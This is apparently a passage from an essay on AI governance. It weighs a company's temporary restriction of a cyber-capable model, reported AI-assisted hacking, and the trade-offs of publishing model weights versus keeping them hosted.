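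The full restriction therefore lasted about two months. If the trend was a good guide, other developers would have reached the same level by around November, so Anthropic could have gained at most perhaps seven months by waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that the selected organisations repaired 5% of their remaining serious flaws each week. About 63% of the flaws would be left after nine weeks, and about 21% after thirty. A longer delay would have protected those organisations better, but everyone else would have waited longer for a useful model, including people who wanted it to defend their own computers.

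On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who paired automated tools with cheap models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial models. Anthropic's restriction could not affect the downloadable models. The resold access shows that a rule about who may use a model works only as well as the company's checks on its customers.

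The evidence is consistent with the restriction having modestly benefited the organisations that Anthropic chose and anyone who uses their software. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A head start helps defenders against attacks like these, provided they use it, though it is hard to count the attacks that were prevented by repairs made in May.

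The organisations that Anthropic didn't choose for early access have a fair complaint under the fourth premise. A small hospital or a poor country's tax office faces the same attackers, and Anthropic alone decided who counted as a defender. But Anthropic stated its reason publicly, and most of those left out would probably accept a short delay that also kept the model from criminals, so the restriction is easier to defend than a ban on rainfall modelling.

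### Publishing models and methods

AI developers have argued about publication since well before their models could do this kind of damage. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, because it feared that people would use it for disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, observed that while large companies were withholding their full models, websites were offering similar tools to anyone. GPT-2 was so weak by present standards that the episode offers little guidance on what to release now, but a company that withholds its model still can't stop others from offering similar tools.

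Hagendorff also pointed out that researchers can publish some of their work and withhold the rest. He ranked what they can share, from a bare idea to a detailed paper, a trained model, and a finished product. The less they share, the more skill someone needs to misuse it. A company can publish a full account of how its model behaves in safety tests without releasing the model. This is far harder with a sulfur sprayer, because a full account of the sprayer is nearly the same as its design.

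When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model if releasing it was a mistake. Once the company publishes the weights for download, it can't do any of this, and other people can remove the safeguards. The unilateralist's curse is therefore especially serious for downloadable models.
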